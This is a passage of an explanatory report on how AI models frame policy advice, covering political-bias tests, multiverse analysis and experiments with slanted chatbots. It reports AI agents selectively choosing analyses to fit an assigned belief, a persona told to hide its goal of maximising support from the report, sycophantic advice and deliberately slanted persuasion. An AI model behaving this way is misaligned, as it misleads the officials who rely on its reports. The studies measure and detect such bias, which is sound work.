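| Model | Neutral wording: in favour | Neutral wording: against | Called good: in favour | Called bad: against |
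|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 67 | 44 | 167 | 197 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 50 | 46 | 148 | 172 |
| Grok-3-mini | 59 | 37 | 147 | 150 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58 | 33 | 122 | 128 |

When prompts were worded neutrally, GPT-4o-mini consistently took a side on 111 issues without being asked to. Some of these issues, such as domestic violence, are hardly controversial, but others divide voters. The models usually argued for whichever side the prompt requested, although they did so less reliably when it meant arguing against something they favoured by default. Their default positions were also very similar, so a second model would rarely have provided a different one.

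A user who asks for an article about capitalism being bad has requested a one-sided article, so the shift between the good and bad versions is not evidence of an error. The neutral versions are closer to a policy question, but readers can learn little about an article's frame from its position for or against an issue. For example, "helping the homeless" was among the five issues on which GPT-4o-mini's answers were most uniformly favourable, but an article can favour helping homeless people and still treat addiction as the only cause of homelessness.

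In *IssueBench*, Röttger and colleagues found that about 250 templates gave almost the same results as 1,000, and that collecting five answers per prompt instead of one added almost nothing. They now recommend 250 templates with one answer per prompt. Three of the 11 earlier tests of open-ended answers that they list used only one template, so those tests could not distinguish a model's general tendency from its reaction to one wording. An official with one narrow question can use fewer than 250 wordings if she is looking only for large shifts.

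AI developers have published tests that compare how models respond to requests from opposing political sides. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. One prompt might ask for an argument for a Democratic policy, and the other for an argument for the Republican alternative. A pair passes as even-handed if the model helps both sides with similar depth, engagement and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 Maverick 66.

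Anthropic ran this test on its own products and used one of them as the main grader, but it published the prompts so that others could repeat the work. Some models ran with their developers' standing instructions and others without, which may have affected their scores. All of these models are now at least about a year old.

A model can score perfectly for even-handedness and still give advice that depends on how the request is framed. It could give one official an excellent case for treatment and another an equally good case for tenancy reform, and the two would leave with opposite plans. Anthropic's second measure, whether an answer acknowledges opposing views, is more relevant to these officials. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged such views most often, in 46 per cent of its answers. In the document that accompanied the later Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported that this model was substantially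 more likely than its predecessor to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) sets a standard closer to a framing test. It allows a model to mirror the user's tone but requires its reasoning, coverage and facts to stay neutral however slanted the prompt is. The test has about 500 questions, five for each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. A grader model scores the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 for five faults. One is asymmetric coverage, which means stressing one legitimate viewpoint or leaving out others when the user did not ask for one side.

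The older GPT-4o and o3 had worst-case bias scores of 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias, while charged ones produced moderate bias, especially those with liberal wording. Asymmetric coverage was among the three most common faults. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but that figure includes the many conversations that have nothing to do with politics, so it is of little use for judging policy work.

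The five versions of a topic are often different questions. On immigration, one question is why conservatives oppose immigrants from the southern border, and another is what an open border would cost. Good answers to these would have little in common, so OpenAI's grader judges each answer against written standards instead of just measuring how much the answers differ. Each topic also has only one question per slant, so an average over 100 topics can show a general pattern, but a result for a single topic could easily come from one unusual phrase.

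### When a model codes the answers

All three of these tests use a model to code or grade the answers, and an official with 200 answers may want to do the same. The effect of coding errors depends on whether they are equally common under every frame. Suppose the coder recognises 90 per cent of the answers that recommend eviction prevention and wrongly adds 5 per cent of the others. If these rates hold under both frames, the measured gap shrinks:

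measured gap = (0.90 − 0.05) × true gap = 0.85 × 70 ≈ 60 points

Coding errors that differ between frames can create a gap where none exists. Suppose the model recommends eviction prevention in 40 per cent of runs, whether the prompt frames the problem as one of tenancy law or of personal difficulties. Answers under the tenancy law frame discuss tenants' rights throughout, so the coder wrongly counts 30 per cent of the answers that don't recommend eviction prevention as recommending it, compared with 5 per cent under the personal difficulties frame. The coder would then report 58 per cent for the tenancy law frame and 43 per cent for the other, a 15-point gap caused entirely by coding errors.

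Hiding the prompt from the coder helps, but the answer often reveals the frame. The official should therefore check the model's coding against a hand-coded sample from each frame, as with consultation replies. She could also code the main result, the recommendation, herself and leave the longer lists of causes and groups to the model. At a minute per answer, finding the recommendation in 200 answers takes a few hours.

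Coarse categories are less prone to labelling errors than fine ones. After their main experiment, Röttger and colleagues checked 900 of the coding model's labels by hand and found that 77 per cent were right. Most of the mistakes confused neighbouring points on the scale, such as "only in favour" and "mostly in favour". Among the 712 answers that took a side, the model put five on the opposite side. But the error table combines the neutral, good and bad versions, so it does not show whether one version had more errors.

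Two graders can agree most of the time and still apply different standards. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness for 92 per cent of the pairs they both graded, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 per cent. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4, the model with the lowest score. Models may also agree because they miss the same problems, so their agreement can't replace a check by people.

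The coding instructions are also a prompt, and their wording can affect the results. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) identifies six ways grading prompts differ, such as whether they open with "You are an expert evaluator" or "Act as a judge", and whether they list the criteria in bullets. An official can write a second version of her coding instructions and run both on the same answers. If the gap between frames changes noticeably, the categories need clearer definitions.

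### Sensitivity auditing

A framing test can only compare the frames someone thought to write. Policy analysts have an older method for finding a frame's hidden assumptions, which they developed for quantitative models such as forecasts of traffic or the costs of climate change. The usual check on such a model, sensitivity analysis, varies the inputs and measures how much the output changes. *What do I make of your latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2013) proposed a broader check called sensitivity auditing, which also questions the model's purpose, assumptions and framing. "Latinorum" comes from an Italian novel in which a priest confuses a young man with Latin, and the paper warns that people can use mathematics in the same way.

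Sensitivity auditing has seven rules. Analysts should watch for mathematics used mainly to impress, search for unstated assumptions, and notice when someone exaggerates or plays down uncertainty to suit a conclusion. They should test the most important assumptions before critics do, and make the model open to inspection. They should also check that their calculations are relevant to the problem as well as correct, and thoroughly analyze uncertainty and sensitivity.

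In the invented city, the analyst who considers only faster rehousing might run a careful sensitivity analysis, varying the monthly inflow from 90 to 110 people and the average time spent homeless under the programme from seven to nine months. The number of homeless people would then range from 630 to 990, and for any given inflow, faster rehousing would still be better than doing nothing. The analysis would look robust even though it left out eviction prevention. An auditor would ask why no programme in the model can change the inflow and who made that choice.

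An official can audit a chatbot's written answer with the same questions, checking what it treats as fixed, whose definition of homelessness it uses, and who would benefit if the council accepted that definition. Unlike a framing test, an audit produces no score, and two auditors may disagree about which assumptions matter. But it can help her choose frames for the test. If she finds that every answer treats the number of evictions as fixed, she can write a version of the question that asks how the council could change that number, then run the test again.

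## How to test whether a statistical conclusion depends on the analyst's choices

An official can give an AI agent the city's records and ask whether a programme worked. The agent writes code, fits a statistical model and reports an estimate, often within the hour. A framing test can show whether the wording of her question changes the advice she gets, but the estimate also depends on choices the question leaves open, such as who counts as homeless and which tenants to compare. Other equally defensible choices could produce a different estimate from the same records.

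### One question with 24 answers

Suppose a city has for several years offered free legal help to tenants facing eviction. Unlike the researchers in the earlier invented trial, the city did not assign the help at random, so the tenants who took it may have been better off or better organised than the rest. An analyst who compares the two groups must make at least three choices.

- She can count tenants who entered a shelter within a year, tenants who slept in a shelter or on the street, or all tenants who lost their home, including those who moved in with relatives.
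- She can study all tenants with an eviction notice or only families with children.
- She can compare the groups as they are, or adjust for income, for income and rent arrears, or for income, arrears and health. Statisticians call the characteristics she adjusts for control variables.

A specification is one full set of the analyst's choices. Three outcomes, two samples and four sets of controls give 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 specifications. In a multiverse analysis, the analyst runs all or many of the defensible specifications and reports the spread of results. The results below are invented and in percentage points. A result of −4 means the outcome was 4 points less common among tenants who took legal help.

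| Outcome and sample | No controls | Income | Income, arrears | Income, arrears, health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entered a shelter, all tenants | −4 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Entered a shelter, families | −3 | −2 | +1 | +2 |
| Shelter or street, all tenants | −5 | −4 | −2 | −1 |
| Shelter or street, families | −4 | −3 | −1 | +1 |
| Lost their home, all tenants | −9 | −8 | −7 | −6 |
| Lost their home, families | −10 | −9 | −8 | −7 |

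The estimates run from −10 to +2, with a median of −3.5, and 20 of the 24 are negative. If each has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3.5 points on either side, 12 of the intervals exclude zero. A supporter of legal help could report −10 and an opponent +2 without either making an arithmetic error.

A specification curve graphs such results. The analyst sorts the estimates from lowest to highest, plots each with its confidence interval, and marks below it the outcome, sample and controls that produced it. In this example, the marks for "lost their home" would all be at the low end.

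The choice of sample hardly changes the average estimate, which is −4.0 for all tenants and −3.6 for families. The choice of outcome changes it much more, from −8 for losing a home to −1 for entering a shelter, perhaps because many tenants who lose their home stay with relatives instead. Adding controls shrinks the average from −5.8 to −1.7, which suggests that the tenants who took legal help were in a better position from the start.

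Some of the 24 results are therefore better answers than others. The specifications without controls probably compare unlike groups, and a council that only wants to know how many shelter beds it needs has little use for the estimates about losing a home. Other specifications don't belong in the analysis. Controlling for whether the landlord withdrew the notice, for instance, would hide part of the programme's effect, because getting notices withdrawn is one of the things lawyers do.

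Experienced researchers also reach different answers from the same data. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a 2018 project in which 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Projects like this take months or years to organise, so few policy questions get one. AI agents can produce a similar range of analyses in hours, but they also make it easy for one person to keep running analyses until she gets a result she likes.

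### Agents that start from opposite beliefs

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents the same data and opposite beliefs. Their main question was how immigration affects public support for the welfare state, and the data came from about 152,000 people who answered an international survey between 1985 and 2016. Three other questions were about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight.

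One persona described the agent as a scientist who wanted much tougher immigration laws and thought immigration undermined support for redistribution. The other wanted much looser laws and thought immigration might increase that support. Both personas included an instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and neither specified a desired result. Each agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, with all its earlier results in view. It then chose one of the 100 models as its main finding. The experiment used 20 agents per persona for each of four questions, producing 160 reports.

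Agents with the pro-immigration persona tended to report that immigration raises support for welfare, while agents with the anti-immigration persona tended to report that it lowers support. Each agent estimated how much support changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point, and the two groups' estimates differed by 2.0 points on average. Forty-two human research teams with opposing views on immigration had earlier differed by 2.8 points when analysing the same survey. The gap between the agents was 72 per cent of the human gap, calculated before rounding. Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link with welfare attitudes, and the two groups' estimates still differed by 0.8 points.

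Most of the reports passed review. An OpenAI model checked a summary of each analysis for methodological errors serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of the 160 reports, and the figures above cover only those. Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics also rated each of 40 reports, and a majority passed 31 of them.

These pass rates are weaker evidence of quality than they look. Another agent had repaired faults in the statistical tests before the review. The human reviewers often disagreed with each other, and their agreement score was only 0.30, where 1 is complete agreement. They also saw only a summary of the chosen specification, as readers of a published paper often do, so they could not tell what the agent had tried and dropped.

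In the agents' logs, the two personas' results were nearly identical in the first round. The gap widened over the next nine rounds as they explored different kinds of analysis, and again when each agent selected its main finding. For example, two agents with opposite personas both began with simple models in which higher immigration was associated with slightly lower support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent took this as evidence of harm, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and planned further adjustments. Either reaction is reasonable by itself, but an agent that looks for faults only in unwelcome results will tend to reach the conclusion it favors.

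The choice of immigration measure had the largest effect on whether an estimate was positive or negative. Analyses that used the stock of immigrants (the share of residents born abroad) tended strongly toward negative estimates, while those that used migration flows tended toward positive ones. The pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using flows. Someone who read only the final report would see a sensible measure and not know that another one tended to give the opposite sign.

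### How unusual a reported result is

To detect this kind of selection, Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, short for multiverse value. It measures how unusual a reported result is among the acceptable analyses of the same data. For a reported result t:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result ≤ t) and (share of analyses with a result ≥ t)

In the invented example, −10 is the lowest of 24 results, so its m-value is 2 × 1/24, or about 0.08. A reported result of −4 is typical. Twelve results are that low or lower and 15 are that high or higher, so its m-value is 2 × 12/24 = 1. Because 0.08 is the lowest m-value possible with 24 specifications, no result can fall in the most extreme 5 per cent unless the multiverse has more than 40 specifications.

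The m-value resembles the p-value, the usual measure of statistical significance, but the two deal with different kinds of uncertainty.

| | p-value | m-value |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | The analysis | The data |
| What varies | The data, as if researchers had drawn other samples | The analysis, as if other analysts had made the choices |
| What a small value means | If there were no effect, chance would rarely give a result this extreme | Few other acceptable analyses give a result this extreme |

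A result can be highly significant and still unusual. One human team analysed the immigration data and estimated an effect 12.2 standard errors below zero, which chance alone would almost never produce. Its m-value was 0.03, so only about 1.5 per cent of the analyses in the comparison set were as negative. A high m-value is not evidence that a claim is true, because a wrong estimate can fall in the middle of the range if every analysis leaves out the same cause.

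Calculating an m-value requires a set of analyses for comparison, but human researchers rarely record the ones they discard. Agentic Bootstrap, a method developed by Miao and colleagues, uses AI agents to generate these analyses. A language model writes personas with opposing beliefs and a neutral one. Twenty agents with each persona go through the ten rounds, and the software keeps every statistical model they fit, including those the agents don't select. A language model then reviews the analyses and removes those with major errors. For the immigration question, 4,392 of about 6,000 analyses remained, and the process cost roughly $100.

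Seventy-one per cent of these analyses gave a negative estimate. The middle 95 per cent ranged from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. Their effect sizes spanned a range about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis. An official who relied on the interval in one report would therefore have greatly underestimated the uncertainty.

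The researchers also calculated m-values for 897 analyses by human teams. If people had picked analyses at random from the agents' set, 5 per cent would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5 per cent did. Miao and colleagues see this as consistent with substantial selective reporting. The excess may also arise because people and agents prefer different methods. About a fifth of the human analyses used types of statistical model that did not appear in the agents' set. An m-value also depends on the personas, prompts and language model used to produce that set. When the researchers rebuilt the set with a different agent, the m-values of 93 per cent of the human analyses stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold.

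### Why another study found little effect of belief

Bertran and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with 4,946 runs by four language models on three datasets. These were the red-card data, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and American survey data on television news and political views. The study used five personas. One was sceptical of the hypothesis, one neutral and one enthusiastic. A fourth told the agent to search exhaustively for the specification that best supported the hypothesis. The fifth added that maximising evidence for the hypothesis was the agent's primary goal and that it must not mention this in the report.

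Another model read the full record of each run and passed 67 per cent of the runs. It excluded 21 to 23 per cent of runs with the first three personas, but more than half of runs with the two personas that searched for support. It screened for some basic faults, such as invented results or estimates of the wrong quantity.

The share of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most confirmation-seeking persona than under the sceptical one, depending on the dataset. Excluding the runs that failed the audit narrowed the gap but did not close it. The share differed only modestly between the sceptical and enthusiastic personas, which expressed different expectations without telling the agent to search for support. This seems to contradict the immigration experiment, where a stated belief was enough to make the results diverge.

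The difference probably comes largely from how much the agents searched. Miao and colleagues required every agent to fit 100 models and pick one. They also told agents with opposing personas to trust their own judgement about which findings were most credible, and began each round's instructions by asking the agent to recall its perspective. Bertran and colleagues set no quota, and they kept a long neutral prompt about rigour and documentation for their sceptical and enthusiastic personas. The gap in the immigration experiment was also close to zero after one round, so a belief may matter little until an agent has many results to choose from.

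The two studies also measured different things. One compared the sizes of estimates and the other counted yes-or-no verdicts, and an estimate can shift noticeably without changing a verdict. Bertran and colleagues fixed in advance the quantity every agent had to estimate, which left less room for choice, but that is unlikely to be the main reason because Miao and colleagues found a similar gap when they fixed it too. Nobody has yet varied these features one at a time, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

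Studies of human analysts disagree in a similar way. Bertran and colleagues cite two many-team projects, one on red cards and one on immigration, in which analysts' prior beliefs had little association with their results. But a later analysis of the immigration project found the ideological gap that served as the benchmark for the AI agents.

An official who mentions in passing that she expects legal help to work will probably shift a single analysis only a little. If she keeps asking for refinements until the numbers look right, she is selecting the result herself, even if the agent has no persona. Bertran and colleagues argue that anyone who publishes an AI-generated analysis should also publish the exact prompts, along with the code and data. A council could ask its consultants to do the same.

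### Whether agents can settle the question among themselves

If agents disagree, they can review one another's work. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) tried this with 150 agents, which studied ten years of trading data on one American stock-market fund and answered six questions, such as whether trading volume had grown. Agents that measured volume in dollars found growth of about 6.1 per cent a year, and those that counted shares found a decline of about 4.6 per cent. Both can be true if the share price rose. The choice of measure accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the agents' answers about volume.

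Written reviews by other agents barely changed the spread of estimates. Although 42 per cent of agents changed their measure after a review, they did not move towards a common answer. The agents then read the five top-rated reports, and where they converged on a measure, the spread fell by 80 to 99 per cent. But 87 per cent of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68 per cent of those that had used shares switched to dollars. If the reports had contained a good reason to prefer one measure, most agents should have moved in the same direction. Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents were largely imitating the reports.

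The agents also used a narrower range of methods than people do. All 150 fitted a trend line to the data, and none used an approach based on relative changes, which 58 per cent of human teams had chosen for similar questions. This may be partly because the instructions asked for an average change per year. The choice of language model also mattered. In a separate check, 34 of 35 OpenAI agents counted shares, so a user who ran only those agents would have seen little disagreement about volume and might have thought the question settled.

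### How published findings hold up

Officials rely on published studies more often than on their own analyses. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) re-examined 324 papers that draw on 13 natural experiments. A natural experiment is an event, such as a new law in some states, that affects some people or firms and not others. Researchers use these events to estimate effects without running a trial. The papers were about finance and accounting, but policy researchers use the same methods.

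For each paper, one agent reproduced the main estimate and another listed the choices behind it. A third agent rated every option as valid, questionable or invalid, based on whether the resulting specification fit the paper's claim, was statistically sound and did not duplicate another. This agent also set the final specifications and the significance test before any agent estimated the alternatives. Other agents then ran the specifications and checked the code.

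The median paper involved 26 choices with 215 options in total. With eight options per choice, there would be 8²⁶ specifications, or about 3 × 10²³, too many to run. The agents therefore varied only the four to eight choices that seemed most important, which gave a median of 192 specifications per paper.

On average, 68 per cent of a paper's specifications gave an effect in the published direction, but only 25 per cent did so with a p-value below 0.10. In 16 per cent of the papers, a single choice decided the result: the claim held in at least half of the specifications under one option and in at most a tenth under another. Among papers where any choice made a difference, the most influential choice was most often how to define the outcome, as in the invented example.

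The 25 per cent figure probably understates how well the original findings hold up. The agents had to rebuild the data for most papers, and they reproduced only 42 per cent of the main estimates. When they could find the original data or code, they reproduced 15 of 18. Among the papers whose main estimate they reproduced, an average of 41 per cent of specifications supported the claim.

Gao and Xiao also warn that a credible study's result need not hold in every specification, because a real effect can lose significance when an analytic choice adds noise. If referees required every result to pass every check, researchers might report only the checks that pass. An official who learns that a study's result on legal help holds in 40 per cent of specifications should find out where it fails. If it fails only when the researchers count shelter stays, and her council cares about keeping families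 in their homes, the study may still be good evidence.

An analyst can also run a narrower check on a single study. Bertran and colleagues gave AI agents the documented method of one human team from the red card project and let them fill in whatever the team had left unstated. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the unstated choices made little difference in that study.

### Choices that fixed lists miss

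A multiverse analysis covers only the choices that someone has listed. Bertran and colleagues sorted the agents' decisions about the red card data using 21 categories fixed in advance, but a third of the 1,120 decisions they extracted fitted none of them. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes software that builds the list from the analysts' code instead.

A language model first divides each script into decisions and matches the same decision across scripts, even if the wording differs. It then checks whether one competent analyst could make two given decisions in the same script. If not, they are alternative answers to one question. People settle the uncertain cases and can trace every entry to the lines of code behind it. The written reports omitted between 7 and 9 per cent of the decisions in the code, so a list based on the reports would have missed them.

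A long list is hard to use unless it separates contested choices from settled ones. For each choice, Balaji and colleagues calculate an effective number of options:

effective number = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of analyses that take option i. If 90 per cent of analysts take one option and 10 per cent the other, the effective number is 1 / (0.81 + 0.01) ≈ 1.2, so the choice is nearly settled. A split of 60 to 40 gives about 1.9. In 223 analyses of the red card data, 19 of them by human teams, the software found 17 choices that arose in at least a quarter of the analyses and had more than 1.5 effective options. The choice of how to calculate standard errors, which few officials would think to ask about, had the most influence on whether an agent judged the hypothesis supported.

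Adding more choices doesn't always improve the analysis. Balaji and colleagues cite critics who warn that a multiverse full of arbitrary alternatives becomes a "black hole". In the invented example, 100 careless specifications could hide a real effect of legal help. The software's display therefore shows which choices are contested but not which way each option shifts the result, so that reviewers judge each option on its merits. A council's analysts can do something similar without special software by removing options they can't defend before running the analysis.

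### Robustness within a frame and across frames

The share of specifications that support a claim depends on which ones people or agents choose to list, so it is not the probability that the claim is true. In the invented example, 12 of 24 confidence intervals exclude zero, or 50 per cent. Suppose the analyst keeps the same city records but replaces "lost their home within a year" with three nearly identical outcomes, measured after 11, 12 and 13 months, and they all give similar results. Now 28 of 40 intervals exclude zero, or 70 per cent. If she instead drops that outcome, 4 of 16 exclude zero, or 25 per cent.

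Rules against duplicates prevent the crudest inflation of this kind, but no rule can add an option that nobody thought of. Gao and Xiao write that a specification no agent proposed "casts no vote". As with a coverage check, a council can reduce the risk of omissions by asking landlords, tenants and others who disagree about the programme what is missing.

Even a very good list of specifications usually stays within one problem frame. Suppose an agent studies which of a city's residents become homeless and finds in all 1,000 specifications that addiction raises the risk. The finding is robust within the frame of personal difficulties. But as noted earlier, differences between residents cannot by themselves explain a rise in the city's homeless population, however many specifications give the same result. An official who reads "robust across 1,000 specifications" might put the whole budget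 into treatment, although the agent never compared treatment with building housing.

Some multiverse analyses deliberately keep the frame fixed. When Gao and Xiao calculated how many specifications supported each published claim, they left out options that changed what the estimate measured, such as a longer period when the paper was about short-term effects. That is the right rule for testing a published claim, but a council choosing between programmes may find the excluded options more useful, because a programme that looks good after six months may look poor after five years.

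Testing a conclusion across frames requires measuring different outcomes, often with different data. An analyst can use court records to test whether legal help prevents evictions, and comparisons between cities to test whether more building goes with less homelessness. The analyst can run a separate multiverse for each question, but pooling the results into one percentage would make no sense. If legal help reduces evictions in most specifications of the first analysis, and building reduces homelessness in most specifications of the second, both findings can be true. The council would still have to work out how many people each programme would keep housed for the same money, and how soon.

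## How officials adopt or correct a model's framing

The harm from a model's narrow framing depends on how often officials adopt it. An official who receives a model's draft on homelessness can accept it, edit it or discard it. If she notices that the draft leaves out legal help for tenants and adds it before the council decides, the omission does no harm.

Many officials now read AI-generated drafts. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in ten countries in March 2025 for *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026). Sixty-eight per cent had used generative AI at work, often to edit documents or write and review reports. Workers in social welfare and housing were the least likely to use any kind of AI, but 53 per cent of them did. The researchers recruited everyone through an online survey platform, whose members are probably keener on technology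 than their colleagues, so the true shares may be lower.

### Experiments with slanted chatbots

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng et al., 2024) tested whether a chatbot's slant affects its users' decisions. The participants were 299 Americans recruited online, half Democrats and half Republicans. Each talked to a version of GPT-3.5 that was either neutral or instructed to take a liberal or conservative position, without knowing which version they had.

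In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four areas. They asked the chatbot for feedback on a first budget, discussed it and then submitted a final one. The table shows the average change, in percentage points of the budget, for people whose chatbot leaned against their own party.

| Area | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
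| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

In a £10 million budget, the Democrats' cut to education would be £570,000. Because any feedback might lead people to revise a budget, the fair comparison is with people who used the neutral chatbot. Four of the eight changes were statistically significant in that comparison: education and veterans for the Democrats, and education and public safety for the Republicans.

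The other task measured opinions on little-known subjects, such as multifamily housing, which liberals tend to support. On the liberal-supported subjects, the odds of a larger shift toward the conservative position were about four times as high with the conservative chatbot as with the neutral one, among both Democrats and Republicans. The liberal chatbot had no additional effect, apparently because the neutral one already moved both groups in a liberal direction. An official may therefore change her mind about an unfamiliar policy after talking to a chatbot that nobody intended to be biased.

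The researchers then had GPT-4 label the budget conversations. All three chatbots used similar persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values and repetition, although the test for a difference came close to significance (p = 0.07), so their techniques may have differed too. They framed the choice differently: the conservative chatbot talked about the safety of citizens and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal one talked about a more equitable society and vulnerable residents. The chatbots also made recommendations along with this framing, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

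Recognising the slant did not seem to protect people. Just over half of the participants with a slanted chatbot noticed the bias, and Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference between their shifts and those of the others, though the sample may have been too small to detect one. People who said they knew more about AI than most were less affected in a few comparisons, but the researchers treat this as a hypothesis for later studies. Councils therefore have little evidence that a warning label or a short training course would work.

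### How suggestions enter a writer's own text

Officials also write with a model, accepting or changing its sentences as they go. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected the opinions they expressed in their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards.

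In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) analysed records of 1,291 writing sessions with an AI assistant and interviewed 19 other people while replaying what each had just written. The assistant offered a suggestion whenever a writer paused for about two seconds. The odds of a topic appearing in an essay were about four times as high if the assistant had suggested it at least once. Counting only the words people typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high.

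Those figures partly reflect the writers' influence on the assistant, because an assistant that continues a text will suggest addiction to someone already writing about it. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence of the assistant's influence on writers. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people without an assistant, and those with the positive one wrote more about global connections.

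Participants often kept the assistant's framing when they edited its suggestions. One participant deleted "overall" from the suggestion that social media was, overall, good for society, which softened the claim but kept the question of whether the good outweighs the bad. Another had planned to write mostly about benefits but accepted suggestions about fake news and harassment because "they weren't wrong". Participants who disagreed with the assistant sometimes argued against its points, so it still influenced what they wrote about. Participants generally felt in control because they could reject any suggestion, but they could not control which ideas the assistant offered.

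An official might edit a draft treatment plan in the same way. She could replace its clumsy phrases, correct the number of beds and cut a page. The result would sound like her own work but keep the draft's focus on treatment.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two later preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, in which writers' attitudes also moved towards the position of a biased assistant. This can happen even when people ignore the suggestions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

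However, AI advice doesn't always reinforce a user's initial view. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people AI advice in 30 kinds of decision. The model flattered users and mostly offered considerations that supported their initial leanings, yet on average the advice moved them away from those leanings. Most of the experts the researchers surveyed had predicted the opposite. Perhaps even a one-sided answer contains an argument the user had not considered. An official who asks about addiction could therefore become less sure of her diagnosis of the problem, but she still wouldn't learn about legal help for tenants if the answer never mentioned it.

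### Why officials might respond differently

None of these experiments tested civil servants or policy specialists at work. The participants were members of the public, mostly recruited online, with no minister to answer to and no colleagues to review their drafts. Several experiments used older models that researchers had deliberately slanted. An ordinary chatbot's omissions are usually subtler, which could make them less persuasive or harder to notice.

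Most studies inside government have not examined how officials adopt or correct a model's framing. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 143 staff of the Central Bank of Ireland completed document comprehension and data analysis tasks. The research behind ANU's *The future of Generative AI in policy work* recorded what senior public servants from 22 Australian agencies thought of the technology, but did not test their decisions.

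Earlier experiments on algorithmic predictions give some reason for optimism. In one, 1,345 civil servants showed no general tendency to follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert. They took part shortly after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm, which may have made them warier. A prediction is also easier to doubt than a frame, because an official who receives a risk score knows she is supposed to judge it, but she may treat a memo's definition of the problem as background.

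Officials who know housing policy well should be better at spotting a missing remedy than the people in these experiments. But officials also work to deadlines, and many write about subjects they have only recently taken on. To find out whether expertise outweighs these disadvantages, researchers could give officials a memo with one important option removed and count how many ask for it.

### Why omissions are harder to catch than errors

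Suppose a model's memo gives the number of households evicted in the city last year as 900, when the true number is 600. A fact-checker can correct the figure from court records. If the memo doesn't mention evictions, she has no figure to check. She could confirm every sentence, approve the memo and still send the council a list of options without eviction prevention. To notice the gap, she needs her own idea of what the memo should contain.

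People also tend to trust automated systems too much, which researchers call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of it from fields such as aviation: users act on a system's bad advice, and they overlook problems that the system fails to flag. Officials may likewise overlook a remedy that a model leaves out. The report also cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels. They corrected fewer of an AI system's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI.

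Reviewing policy advice is much more complex than checking labels, but the effort of making a correction probably matters there too. An official can change 900 to 600 in a moment. To add eviction prevention to a memo shortly before the meeting, the official has to find evidence, estimate costs and perhaps rewrite the recommendation.

Good prose can also make readers less suspicious. One person Bhat and colleagues interviewed thought the assistant's vocabulary sounded like that of someone who had researched the subject, and later began accepting suggestions without reading them in full.

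### What the CRAFT principles would catch

The five CRAFT principles of Fourie and colleagues are control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. The last column of the table covers whether applying each one would reveal that a memo on homelessness leaves out legal help for tenants.

| Principle | What officials should do | Would it reveal the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Decide what to use the model for, and stay able to do the work without it | Possibly, if they list the options themselves |
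| Rigour | Check the output against original sources and human expertise | Checking sources would not; asking a housing lawyer might |
| Accountability | Name a person who answers for each decision | Not directly, though that person has a reason to look |
| Fairness | Identify groups, ideas and perspectives that the model has under-represented, and consult other sources | Yes, if they look for missing remedies as well as missing groups |
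| Transparency | State where and how they used the model, in more detail if it contributed to the substance | Only if they include the prompt |

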